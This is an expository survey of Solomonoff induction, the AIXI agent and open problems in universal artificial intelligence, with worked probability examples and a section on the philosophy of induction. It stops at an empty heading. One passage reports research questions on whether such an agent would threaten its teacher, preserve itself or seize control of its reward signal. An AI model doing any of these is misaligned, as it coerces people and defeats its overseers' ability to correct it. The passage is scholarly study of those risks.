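# Open problems in universal induction and universal artificial intelligence

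## What are universal induction and AIXI?

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff founded in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data so far as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages the programs' predictions using those weights. Universal artificial intelligence extends the theory from prediction to action, centring on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to learn about an unknown world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, and researchers study them as ideals against which to compare practical methods. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".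 Many of the field's open problems concern whether that description is right.

The theory treats data as a string of symbols, and learning as assigning probabilities to the next symbol. This loses little generality. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that this setup covers both classification and time-series forecasting, and anything a computer can store is already a string of bits.

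### Programs as explanations

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, provided its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate. Fix one universal machine $U$ as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt:

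$$K(x) := \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it. A typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most an additive constant, though the constant can be large.

Kolmogorov complexity looks only at the shortest program. Solomonoff's universal prior, $M$, counts them all. Take a version of $U$ that reads its program from left to right, prints symbols it can never take back, and need not halt. Feed it coin flips instead of a program. $M(x)$ is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

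$$M(x) := \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum is over minimal programs. A program is minimal if $U$ has read all of its bits, and none after them, when it finishes printing $x$. Each program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$ because that is the probability of producing it with $\ell$ fair coin flips.

For example, suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them: a 5-bit program that prints 01 over and over, and a 12-bit program that prints 010101 followed by ones forever. Their weights are $2^{-5}=1/32$ and $2^{-12}=1/4096$, a ratio of 128 to 1. The 5-bit program prints 0 next and the 12-bit program prints 1, so $M$ gives probability 128/129, or about 0.992, to a 0 and 1/129 to a 1. If the next bit is a 1, the 5-bit program no longer fits the data, and the 12-bit program has all the remaining weight.

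We can measure surprise as $-\log_2$ of the probability that $M$ gave to what happened. The first six bits had probability $129/4096$, which is 4.99 bits of surprise, and the seventh had probability $1/129$, which is another 7.01 bits. The total is 12 bits, exactly the length of the program that turned out to be right, and later bits add no surprise. On a real reference machine, many other programs also print the same sequence, and their weight can only reduce the total.

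### The same prior as a Bayes mixture

Deterministic programs seem poorly suited to noisy data. The usual Bayesian approach is to start with a list of candidate probability distributions $\nu$, give each a prior weight $w_\nu$, and predict with the weighted average $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, called a Bayes mixture. Bayes' rule updates the weights as evidence arrives. A natural choice of candidates is all computable distributions, with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

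Unfortunately no program can list exactly the computable distributions. Doing so would require telling which programs go on producing output forever, and Turing's halting problem rules that out. The mathematician Leonid Levin's remedy, from 1970, was to enlarge the class to one that a program can list, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose some probability along the way:

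$$\nu(\epsilon)\le 1,\qquad \nu(x)\ \ge\ \sum_a \nu(xa)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string and $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. Lower semicomputable means that a program can approximate the value from below, with no way of knowing how close it has come. $M$ itself is the standard example. Run all programs in parallel, and each time one of them finishes printing $x$, add its weight to a running total. The total climbs towards $M(x)$ and never falls, but a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print $x$ tomorrow.

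The mixture over this larger class turns out to be $M$ again. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a short derivation. Every program for $U$ that prints anything consists of a code word $I(i)$, which names some machine $T_i$, and then a program for that machine. Grouping the sum by code word gives

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

where $\lambda_{T_i}(x)$ is the chance that $T_i$, fed with coin flips, prints something beginning with $x$. These $\lambda_{T_i}$ run through all the lower semicomputable semimeasures (leaving aside the value at the empty string), so the sum over programs was a Bayes mixture all along. Noise gets in because some machines turn random input into random output. A machine that merely copies its input, for instance, contributes the hypothesis of a fair coin. Wood and colleagues also proved the converse: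 any mixture over the class, if its weights are lower semicomputable, is the $M$ of some universal machine.

### Where the missing probability goes

$M$ is only a semimeasure, because some programs print $x$ and then stop, or compute forever without printing anything more. Add to the toy case an 8-bit program that prints 010101 and falls silent. Its weight is $16/4096$. The three programs now give 128/145 to a 0, 1/145 to a 1, and 16/145, about 11 per cent, to no next symbol at all. Normalisation restores the sum to one by rescaling at every step:

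$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa) := M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{\sum_b M(xb)}$$

In the toy case, this restores the predictions of 128/129 and 1/129. It removes only the silent program's share and leaves the ratio between the two predictions unchanged.

Wood and colleagues proved that the fraction of probability lost at every string $x$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(\ell(x))}$. They take any program for $x$ and put the instruction "stop after $\ell(x)$ symbols" in front of it, which gives a slightly longer program that outputs $x$ and then nothing more. The meaning of the loss is less settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two interpretations. The lost probability could be a real chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would mean death, or it could be a defect of the predictors, to be treated as ignorance about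 what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match any actual chance of death.

### Solomonoff's bound

The main reason to take $M$ seriously is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose the data are bits drawn from a distribution $\mu$ that the predictor does not know, and suppose only that $\mu$ is computable. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+O(1)$$

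where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, the expectation is over data drawn from $\mu$, and $M(0\mid x)$ means $M(x0)/M(x)$. The total squared error over an infinite future is finite, and apart from an additive constant it is proportional to the complexity of the truth. For larger alphabets, Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, gives the bound as $K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1)$, with the errors for all symbols added together.

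The theorem rests on dominance, the property that $M$ is everywhere at least a fixed fraction of each rival. In the mixture form this is immediate, since dropping every term of the sum but one can only make it smaller. Taking logarithms then gives the whole argument in a line:

$$M(x)\ge c\,2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log_2 M(x)\ \le\ -\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu)+O(1)$$

So $M$'s total surprise on a string of any length exceeds that of the true distribution by at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra surprise at that step, measured in natural logarithms. Summing over steps gives Solomonoff's bound.

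If $\mu$ has a complexity of 100 bits, and ignoring the additive constant, the total squared error is at most about 35. The expected number of steps at which $M$ is off by more than 0.1 is therefore below 3,500, however long the sequence runs. The bound does not require independent data or a stationary process. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also describes how fast $M$ converges on sequences without noise: the probability that $M$ does not assign to the correct next symbol is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. However, the theorem does not show when the errors will occur, and because $K$ is incomputable, there is no general way to calculate the bound for a given $\mu$.

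### From predictor to agent

A predictor of this kind does not affect what it observes, but an agent does, and the theory describes the agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept, consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, or its probabilities, from the history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. Both rules can be complex, and the next percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago.

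The value of a policy is its expected future reward. In the notation of Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, with $h_{<t}$ written here for the history before step $t$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) := \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\ \Big|\ h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t := \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

The numbers $\gamma_k$ are discount weights whose finite sum keeps the total discounted reward finite. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts the value on the same scale as a single reward.

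Environments, like predictors, can leak probability, and this definition treats a leak as zero reward from then on. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken there is a one-half chance that the environment stops for good before giving the reward. With $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 has value 1, while always choosing action 2 has value $\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot 2\cdot 2^{-t}=2/3$.

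If the agent knew the true environment, choosing well would be a matter of planning. AIXI does not know it, and plans with the universal mixture instead. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for a lifetime of $m$ steps and without discounting:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

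The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- Each $q$ is a program for a complete world, which takes in the agent's actions and prints percepts. The last sum is the total weight of the worlds that would answer the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$ with exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$. The first $k-1$ percepts have already happened, so any world that contradicts the history contributes nothing.
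- The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the reward from now until the end of the lifetime.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum picks the best action given everything up to that point. The order matters, as it does in chess, because the agent will see the world's next move before it has to choose its own.
- The outermost $\arg\max$ gives the action that AIXI takes now.

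AIXI's formula has no explicit instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as solved "implicitly", which the toy weights can illustrate. Suppose the history leaves two possible worlds, one with a 5-bit program and one with a 12-bit program. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Lever B gives 0 in the simpler world and 1 in the more complex one. Compared with pulling A, trying B once loses 0.5 with probability 128/129 and gains 0.5 on every remaining step with probability 1/129. AIXI therefore tries B if more than 128 steps remain, and otherwise never does.

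Dominance carries over to the mixture of environments, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If the true environment is in the class, the agent's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes. As Leike stresses, the agent generally does not learn what would have followed from actions it did not take.

### Why neither can run

The approximation described earlier can only rise towards $M$, but a forecast is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, which can move either way while the estimates of both numbers are still rising. In the toy case with two programs, suppose the 12-bit program runs quickly and the 5-bit program takes a year to print its first seven symbols. For most of that year the estimated probability of a 1 is 100 per cent, and then it drops to 1/129. The forecast is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but the guesses may rise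 and fall before then and nothing shows when they have settled.

The normalised universal prior is limit-computable too, but nothing stronger, so normalising gives up the guarantee that estimates only rise. Counting only programs that print forever would also avoid the leak, but the resulting mixture is not even limit-computable, at least for some reference machines, according to results collected in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

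Any predictor that converges on every computable sequence must be incomputable, so cleverer programming would not help. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives probability one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it. Sterkenburg also doubts that being able to approximate $M$ helps much, because anyone issuing a forecast has to decide when to stop waiting for a better estimate. If a computable rule makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and the proof applies to it; otherwise, no one can carry out the method.

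AIXI inherits all of this and also has a difficulty with ties. Its actions are not limit-computable in general, as Leike showed, although Hutter had described them that way in 2009. When two actions have the same value, the estimates of their values can keep overtaking each other forever, so the choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem and is limit-computable, but it would still be hopeless to run. With two actions and two possible percepts, looking 50 steps ahead means considering $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible futures and, for each one, every program that might produce it. The computable versions limit program length and running time.

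## Which problems did the field set itself?

By the late 2000s, researchers understood prediction well, but they had no guarantee for AIXI comparable to Solomonoff's bound, which covered every computable source of data. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Legg (2008) attributed the gaps in the theory partly to how few people worked on universal agents and partly to how hard it was to prove anything about them.

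A year later Hutter set out 28 open problems, most of them from his 2005 book and a 2007 paper. He chose questions whose answers had a realistic chance of advancing the field. Twelve concern induction, and six of those are puzzles from the philosophy of science and statistics, mostly about what counts as evidence. Hutter had already argued that Solomonoff's theory resolves these puzzles, but he doubted that the arguments would convince many people yet. He wanted at least one accessible article on each. The other six induction problems are mathematical questions about $M$.

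Nine more problems concern the sense in which AIXI is optimal, and four concern whether it is unique or has serious rivals. The last three are about defining intelligence. They start from a measure that came out of the theory, which rates an agent by its performance across a large range of environments. AIXI has the highest possible score.

Hutter ranked all 28 by importance and by difficulty, with 1 for the most important or the hardest:

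| Group | Problem | Question | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Zero prior | How can evidence support "all ravens are black" if its prior probability is zero? | 12 | 26 |
| Induction | Black ravens | Does seeing something that is neither black nor a raven support the same law? | 6 | 4 |
| Induction | Grue | Why expect emeralds to stay green instead of turning blue after some date? | 13 | 10 |
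| Induction | Reparametrisation | How can a prior treat infinitely many hypotheses evenly, however we label them? | 14 | 20 |
| Induction | Old evidence | Can facts known before a theory existed support it? | 15 | 27 |
| Induction | Other issues | How should the theory handle prior knowledge and continuous classes of models? | 7 | 21 |
| Induction | Selected bits | Can $M$ predict the regular bits of a sequence that is otherwise incomputable? | 16 | 11 |
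| Induction | Natural machines | Which reference machines are the natural ones? | 2 | 1 |
| Induction | Martin-Löf convergence | Does some universal prior converge on every individually random sequence? | 26 | 5 |
| Induction | Generalised mixtures | For which other classes of distributions does convergence hold? | 22 | 17 |
| Induction | Lower bounds | Does normalising $M$ remove its occasional bad predictions? | 27 | 22 |
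| Induction | AIXI as predictor | Does AIXI predict sequences as well as $M$ does? | 8 | 6 |
| Optimality | Meaning of optimality | In what sense can a learning agent be optimal? | 4 | 12 |
| Optimality | Limited classes | What performance can we prove for AIXI in restricted kinds of environment? | 23 | 7 |
| Optimality | General mixtures | If some policy succeeds, does the Bayes-mixture agent succeed too? | 17 | 13 |
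| Optimality | Aspects of intelligence | Does AIXI provably have creativity, planning and similar traits? | 9 | 23 |
| Optimality | Unbounded horizon | How fast do predictions converge as the agent looks further ahead? | 10 | 15 |
| Optimality | Reinforcement learning | How does AIXI's learning speed compare with standard algorithms? | 20 | 28 |
| Optimality | Posterization | Can complexities given the history replace prior complexities? | 21 | 18 |
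| Optimality | Irrelevant inputs | How well does AIXI cope with complex but useless observations? | 11 | 16 |
| Optimality | Grain of truth | Can an agent's hypotheses include other agents like itself? | 1 | 3 |
| Uniqueness | Expert advice | Can a rival agent learn from a pool of experts? | 18 | 8 |
| Uniqueness | Random actions | What if the universal prior also covers the agent's own actions? | 19 | 14 |
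| Uniqueness | Structure of AIXI | Do a few axioms characterise AIXI? | 24 | 2 |
| Uniqueness | Parameters | How far does AIXI depend on its horizon, reference machine and interface? | 28 | 24 |
| Intelligence | Comparing measures | How does the AIXI-based measure relate to IQ and other tests? | 25 | 19 |
| Intelligence | Practical measures | Is there a version of the measure that a computer can run? | 3 | 9 |
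| Intelligence | Experiments | Do scores on such a version match other evidence of ability? | 5 | 25 |

Hutter thought a satisfactory solution to the grain of truth problem would deserve a Nobel prize or a Turing award. He called his rankings of the problems rough, and they do not always match his commentary. He described the meaning of optimality as the most important and probably hardest problem in the optimality group. But his final ranking puts grain of truth above it in importance and two others in the group above it in difficulty. A third ranking, by the time each problem would take, puts the raven paradox first.

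### Missing proofs and missing definitions

Hutter opened the paper with a remark by Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed much of the theory of sequential decisions, that in some parts of mathematics merely stating the problem precisely is a major difficulty. Several of the 28 problems have this difficulty, but others, such as the lower-bounds problem, need only a proof. $M$ predicts poorly at occasional steps whose number has a short description, and the easy way to show this uses the probability that $M$ loses to silent programs. Hutter conjectured that the normalised prior has the same weakness, and it is clear what this conjecture means and what would refute it.

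The problem of natural machines cannot be stated as something to prove until someone defines "natural". Hutter more modestly suggested listing the properties a good reference machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all. Optimality is harder to define, because a definition can be too weak as well as too strong. Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but he did not think that was enough. No agent can meet a definition that requires the maximum reward from the first step in every environment, because an agent needs time to learn which environment it is in.

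Hutter's advice for such problems was to propose a definition, turn the question into a conjecture, prove or refute it, and repeat. These problems are hard to close because critics can still reject the definition after a theorem settles the conjecture. Three of the four problems he ranked most important lack a definition. The fourth, grain of truth, is only partly defined. Whether a class of environments contains the agent built from it is a precise question, but Hutter wanted an "interesting" class, which is not a precise requirement.

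### How the list changed

Most of the later lists come from Hutter, his co-authors or his students, so they are better evidence of how this small group's interests changed than of what AI researchers in general thought important.

Hutter (2010) made the first revision, a slight one, in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, keeping three of the four groups and dropping uniqueness. He again singled out the grain of truth problem. He called the search for a single best universal machine the most important open problem in algorithmic randomness, the study of what makes an individual sequence random, and thought solving it would take a conceptual breakthrough. He was more hopeful about persuading AI researchers and philosophers that the theory had solved induction and AI in principle, which he expected to take about a decade.

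Two years later, Hutter (2012) asked less abstract questions in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot released into society, and asked whether it would threaten its teacher to get more reward, whether it would learn to preserve itself or need that built in, and whether it would hack its own reward system. He guessed "likely no" to the last question, reasoning that if it did, the agent would die and so collect little reward in the long run.

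Everitt and Hutter were more worried about this in a 2018 chapter on universal artificial intelligence. They argued that an agent that maximises reward has no simple reason to leave the reward signal alone if taking control of it is the most effective way to get more reward. The chapter lists nine challenges without ranking them. Optimality, natural machines and agents that reason about each other carry over from 2009. The new ones include how an embodied agent should reason about itself, where its rewards should come from, and what personal identity means for an agent that someone could teleport. The list leaves out the earlier problems about ravens, emeralds and measures of intelligence.

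The question about rewards led to a more general kind of agent, the utility agent, which maximises some function $u(h)$ of its history $h$. If $u(h)$ is the total discounted reward, the agent is an ordinary reward-maximiser. If $u(h)=-M(h)$, the agent seeks histories that are unlikely under the universal prior $M$, and so tries to learn as much as it can. Everitt and Hutter think the main difficulty is specifying $u$, since people struggle to state their goals precisely even in their own language.

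The 2024 textbook, which Hutter and colleagues describe as a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, has chapters on multi-agent settings, computational aspects and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Cole Wyeth compared the two books in a comment on the LessWrong post *new intro textbook on aixi*. He found the new book's treatment of convergence guarantees less optimistic, which he attributed to Leike's results, and noted that the book draws on Leike's work on grain of truth and on how far AIXI is from being computable. Computability was not among the 28 problems, perhaps because in 2009 Hutter took AIXI's actions to be limit-computable.

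Wyeth's own list for alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, is further from the original. Wyeth first asks exactly how incomputable AIXI and its approximations are. He then asks for a theory of AIXI with general utility functions, including ones that depend on the true state of the world as well as on what the agent perceives. Some of the 2009 problems survive in new forms. For instance, the problem of choosing a reference machine becomes the question of when a short sequence of observations can make one machine's predictions agree with another's. Wyeth thought his ideas on embedded agents were still too exploratory to yield a list of explicit mathematical problems, so the field again lacked definitions in that area.

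### Posterization, axioms and expert advice

Neither the 2010 summary nor the 2018 list includes any of these three problems from 2009.

"Posterization" is Hutter's word for replacing quantities fixed at the start of an agent's life with their counterparts given the history so far. For many quantities the theory still works after the swap. The awkward case is the weights. An environment $\nu$ starts with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and after a history $h$ Bayes' rule changes this to

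$$w_\nu(h)=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

where $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are the probabilities that $\nu$ and the mixture gave to the percepts in $h$, given the actions. One would hope that this is roughly $2^{-K(\nu\mid h)}$, where $K(\nu\mid h)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ when it has $h$ as an extra input. If it were, the price of not knowing the true environment $\mu$ would fall from $K(\mu)$ bits at the start to $K(\mu\mid h)$ later on, perhaps only a few bits once the history had revealed most of what there was to learn. Hutter hoped to use this to strengthen a bound on AIXI's performance that was too weak to be of practical use. But the two quantities are not equal in general.

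Suppose, for example, that the first million or so bits are patternless and that the world then repeats them forever. Given those bits, the very short program "repeat the input" describes this world. Its conditional complexity is therefore low, but only because the input happens to end where the repetition starts. The data fit equally well with a world where the random bits simply continue. Specifying where the repetition starts takes about 20 bits for a typical number of that size, so the true world gets only about a millionth of the posterior weight, or less.

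For pure prediction, Alexey Chernov, Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already improved the error bounds by using a version of complexity that cannot rise as the history gets longer. This rules out the short description used in the example, because "repeat the input" would describe the wrong world once the history grew by one bit. For agents, Hutter suggested grouping environments that are essentially equal, since the mixture contains many copies of each and divides the weight among them. That would not help in the example, because the competing worlds there really are different.

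The second problem was to find axioms for AIXI, a short list of requirements that would uniquely identify it and separate its essential features from technicalities. Hutter knew of some algebraic properties but considered them neither deep nor specific to AIXI. One is that the best attainable value is a convex function of the environment, which means that the best value in a mixture of environments is at most the weighted average of the best values in each. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in another, and lever B does the reverse. With one pull, an agent that knows which world it is in can get 1, but an agent that considers the two worlds equally likely can expect only 1/2. Convexity holds for any reward-maximiser, not just AIXI.

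Hutter ranked the problem of characterising AIXI by axioms second for difficulty, yet Peter Sunehag and Hutter published two papers on it within two years. Hutter's 2012 overview leaves unclear how much they settled, since it reports in one place that an axiomatic characterisation exists and in another that one "seems possible". Axioms that lead only to maximising expected reward under some prior would cover far more agents than AIXI. To single out AIXI, they would also have to fix the universal prior, which again requires choosing a reference machine.

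The third problem was to build a rival to AIXI from prediction with expert advice, in which a learner follows a weighted combination of forecasts from a fixed pool of experts and cuts an expert's weight whenever that expert predicts badly. This approach assumes nothing about the world, not even that it is computable, and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best expert in the pool. By a standard result, with 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the learner can keep its total loss within about 186 of the best expert's. The guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor covers every other predictor, but it holds only on average and only if the data have a computable distribution. Hutter thought it philosophically less of a compromise to make assumptions about predictors than about the world.

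The expert-advice method is much harder to apply to an agent that acts. A forecaster can score every expert after each round, but an agent sees only what followed from the advice it took. Its earlier actions also shape its current situation. A chess adviser who would have castled ten moves ago may have no useful advice for the position that came from not castling, but that is no evidence against the adviser. By 2009, researchers had extended the method to some settings where the agent acts, but not to full reinforcement learning. Hutter expected the full extension to prove impossible. He thought this would help show that AIXI is special, though it would rule out only one kind of rival.

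## Does Solomonoff induction solve the philosophical problem of induction?

The problem of induction, as David Hume posed it in the eighteenth century, is what justifies conclusions about things nobody has observed yet. Logic alone does not justify them, since having seen only black ravens does not rule out a white one. Experience does not justify them either, because anyone who argues that induction will work since it has worked so far is already relying on induction. Hume thought that people would keep expecting flame to be hot out of custom, and that they had no better reason to expect it.

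In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Hutter sought a single theory of prediction and confirmation for every inductive problem, and argued that the universal prior solves or at least eases many old difficulties. In his later list of open problems, he wrote of AIXI that "unlike the induction case, victory cannot be claimed yet". Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter then expanded the 2007 argument for a wider readership in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, and concluded that the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference is arguably solved.

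Formalising induction is a different task from justifying it. Rathmanner and Hutter reply to the sceptics that no generalisation deserves complete certainty, that most people accept this, and that a formal theory can respect it. This is a good answer to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that an unseen case could always overturn a rule, but it does not address Hume's objection, which was about circularity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, come closer when they say that the theory has a purely deductive justification because it rests on mathematics. Solomonoff's bound is a theorem, but it assumes that a computable distribution produces the data, and mathematics does not establish that assumption. The assumption is weaker than the uniformity of nature, since the laws may change tomorrow as long as a program can describe the change.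 For the same reason it provides less reassurance, and the bound does not rule out a large error tomorrow.

The narrower claim, that the universal prior handles puzzles on which earlier formal theories failed, is easier to test.

### Giving a universal law a chance

Suppose that a fraction $\theta$ of all ravens is black and that each sighting is an independent draw. Bayes and Laplace, having no reason to favour any value of $\theta$, spread belief evenly from 0 to 1. After $n$ ravens, all black, the probability that the next $k$ are black as well is then

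$$P(\text{next } k \text{ black}\mid n \text{ black})=\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

For fixed $k$ this probability approaches 1 as sightings accumulate, which seems right. But "all ravens are black" covers infinitely many future ravens, and for any fixed $n$ the probability goes to zero as $k$ grows. This happens because the law requires $\theta$ to be exactly 1, and a smooth prior density assigns probability zero to any single point. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so a law that starts at zero stays there.

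The philosopher Patrick Maher suggested in 2004 that assuming a finite population would avoid this problem. Rathmanner and Hutter tested the suggestion on a hypothetical population of a million ravens, of which an observer has seen a thousand, all black. The probability that all million are black is then about 0.1 per cent, so the observer should be nearly certain that an exception exists, which is not how scientists reason.

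The alternative is to give the law some prior weight, for example by putting half the prior on $\theta=1$ and spreading the other half evenly as before. After 100 black ravens, the two priors compare as follows.

| Prediction after 100 black ravens | Uniform density | Half the weight on $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| The next raven is black | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| The next 100 are all black | 50.2% | 99.5% |
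| All ravens are black | 0% | 99.0% |

If a white raven then turns up, the extra weight has no effect on later predictions, which are the same under both priors.

There is no obvious reason to favour 1 over 0, the 1/2 of a fair coin or the 1/6 of a fair die. Hutter therefore gives every computable value $\theta$ the positive weight $2^{-K(\theta)}$. He could not do the same for every real number, because there are uncountably many of them and the weights must have a finite sum.

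The universal prior $M$ does the same without assuming independent draws. If the data come from any computable distribution that never produces a non-black raven, then with probability one $M$'s confidence in the law tends to 1. This has been proved, and few earlier systems of inductive logic have the same property. However, Leike and Hutter point out that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. A short program can print black ravens up to some enormous but easily described number and then print a white one, and no feasible amount of evidence rules it out. Confidence that the next raven will be black still grows quickly.

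Giving the law positive weight is still a choice, but the uniform density is not neutral either, because anyone who adopts it starts out certain that the law is false.

### Grue emeralds

Nelson Goodman's riddle concerns rival laws that fit the evidence equally well. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue. Why, then, should we expect emeralds first observed after that date to be green rather than blue?

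The obvious reply from universal induction is that a program for grue emeralds has to contain the date. Write 1 for a green emerald and 0 for a blue one. After $n$ green emeralds, Hutter proved, the probability of a switch at the next one is

$$M(0\mid 1^n)\ \approx\ 2^{-K(n)}$$

up to a constant factor. For a typical seven-digit $n$, the right-hand side is around one in a million or smaller.

This probability is much larger for special values of $n$. The number $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, has a very short description, so $M$ gives a higher probability to a switch after exactly that many emeralds than after a random number of similar size. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but observes that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000, and that some natural processes, such as cell division in an early embryo, follow powers of two. The probabilities of a switch sum to a finite value over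 all $n$, so the spikes cannot be both large and frequent. A person who has lost count of the emeralds would also have to average over possible values of $n$, which flattens the spikes.

Goodman anticipated the appeal to simplicity. "Bleen", the counterpart of "grue", means blue before the date and green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word, since defining it in that vocabulary takes a date. Reference machines allow the same reversal, because on a machine that records colours as grue and bleen, the shorter program is the one that predicts emeralds will turn blue.

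The mathematics gives a partial answer. A program that translates between the two vocabularies is about as long as a description of the date, so the two predictors' total log loss differs by at most roughly that many bits on any data. The predictor that uses grue would recover soon after the date, but no observation before the date can favour one machine over the other.

Rathmanner and Hutter would exclude the grue machine as unnatural. They propose to count a machine as natural if a short program can simulate it on an agreed reference machine, but they concede that choosing that reference machine is circular. Goodman asked why our own vocabulary should count as the natural one. Unless someone can justify a reference machine on independent grounds, universal induction only restates his question about words as one about machines, without answering it.

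### Old evidence and new labels

Astronomers knew of an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein produced general relativity, which accounts for it. Most physicists count the drift as strong evidence for the theory, but a Bayesian has trouble explaining why, because the drift was already certain and learning something one already knows changes no probabilities. The rules of Bayesian inference also don't specify what prior a new theory should get, or whether to set it by imagining a world in which nobody had seen the evidence.

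Under the universal prior, every computable hypothesis $H$ is in the mixture from the start with weight $2^{-K(H)}$, even if no human has thought of it yet, so all the data count for or against it in the ordinary way. Theories built to fit the data need longer descriptions and so get less weight. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of the epicycles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the heavens. Suppose a theory "explains" 1,000 patternless bits by listing them. It predicts them perfectly, but its weight is at most about $2^{-1000}$, so it gains nothing over the simple hypothesis of a fair coin, which gives the same bits a probability of $2^{-1000}$.

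This works for an ideal reasoner who has every hypothesis in mind and knows what each one predicts. Physicists in 1915 had neither advantage, and part of what they learned was that general relativity implied the drift. The advice for them would be to give the new theory the prior it should have had and then count the old evidence. This is sensible, but nobody can calculate $K(H)$, so applying it depends on judgements of simplicity that scientists were already making.

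Whether there is "no reason to favour any value" also depends on how one describes the possibilities. For 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls, treating every count of black balls as equally likely gives each count a probability of 1/1001. Treating every sequence of draws as equally likely instead gives a count of 500 a probability of about 2.5 per cent and a count of 1,000 about $10^{-301}$. An observer with this second prior never learns from the draws, because even after 999 black balls in a row, the probability that the next is black is still 50 per cent. Grouping the outcomes differently can also change the prior. If an observer starts recording non-black ravens as white or coloured, and spreads belief evenly over the three proportions, the expected share of black ravens drops from a half to a third before any ravens are observed.

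Some classical priors handle relabelling, but regrouping is harder. Hutter notes that the only symmetric prior in the standard family that stays the same under every regrouping is overconfident, because after a single black raven it gives probability 1 to the next being black. Weights of the form $2^{-K(\theta)}$ do better. If a program of $c$ bits converts one description into the other and back, complexities change by at most about $c$ bits, and weights by a factor of at most about $2^c$. Hutter proved a similar result for regrouping. A 20-bit program can change weights by a factor of about a million, which is negligible after enough data but can be decisive before then.

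### Black ravens and green apples

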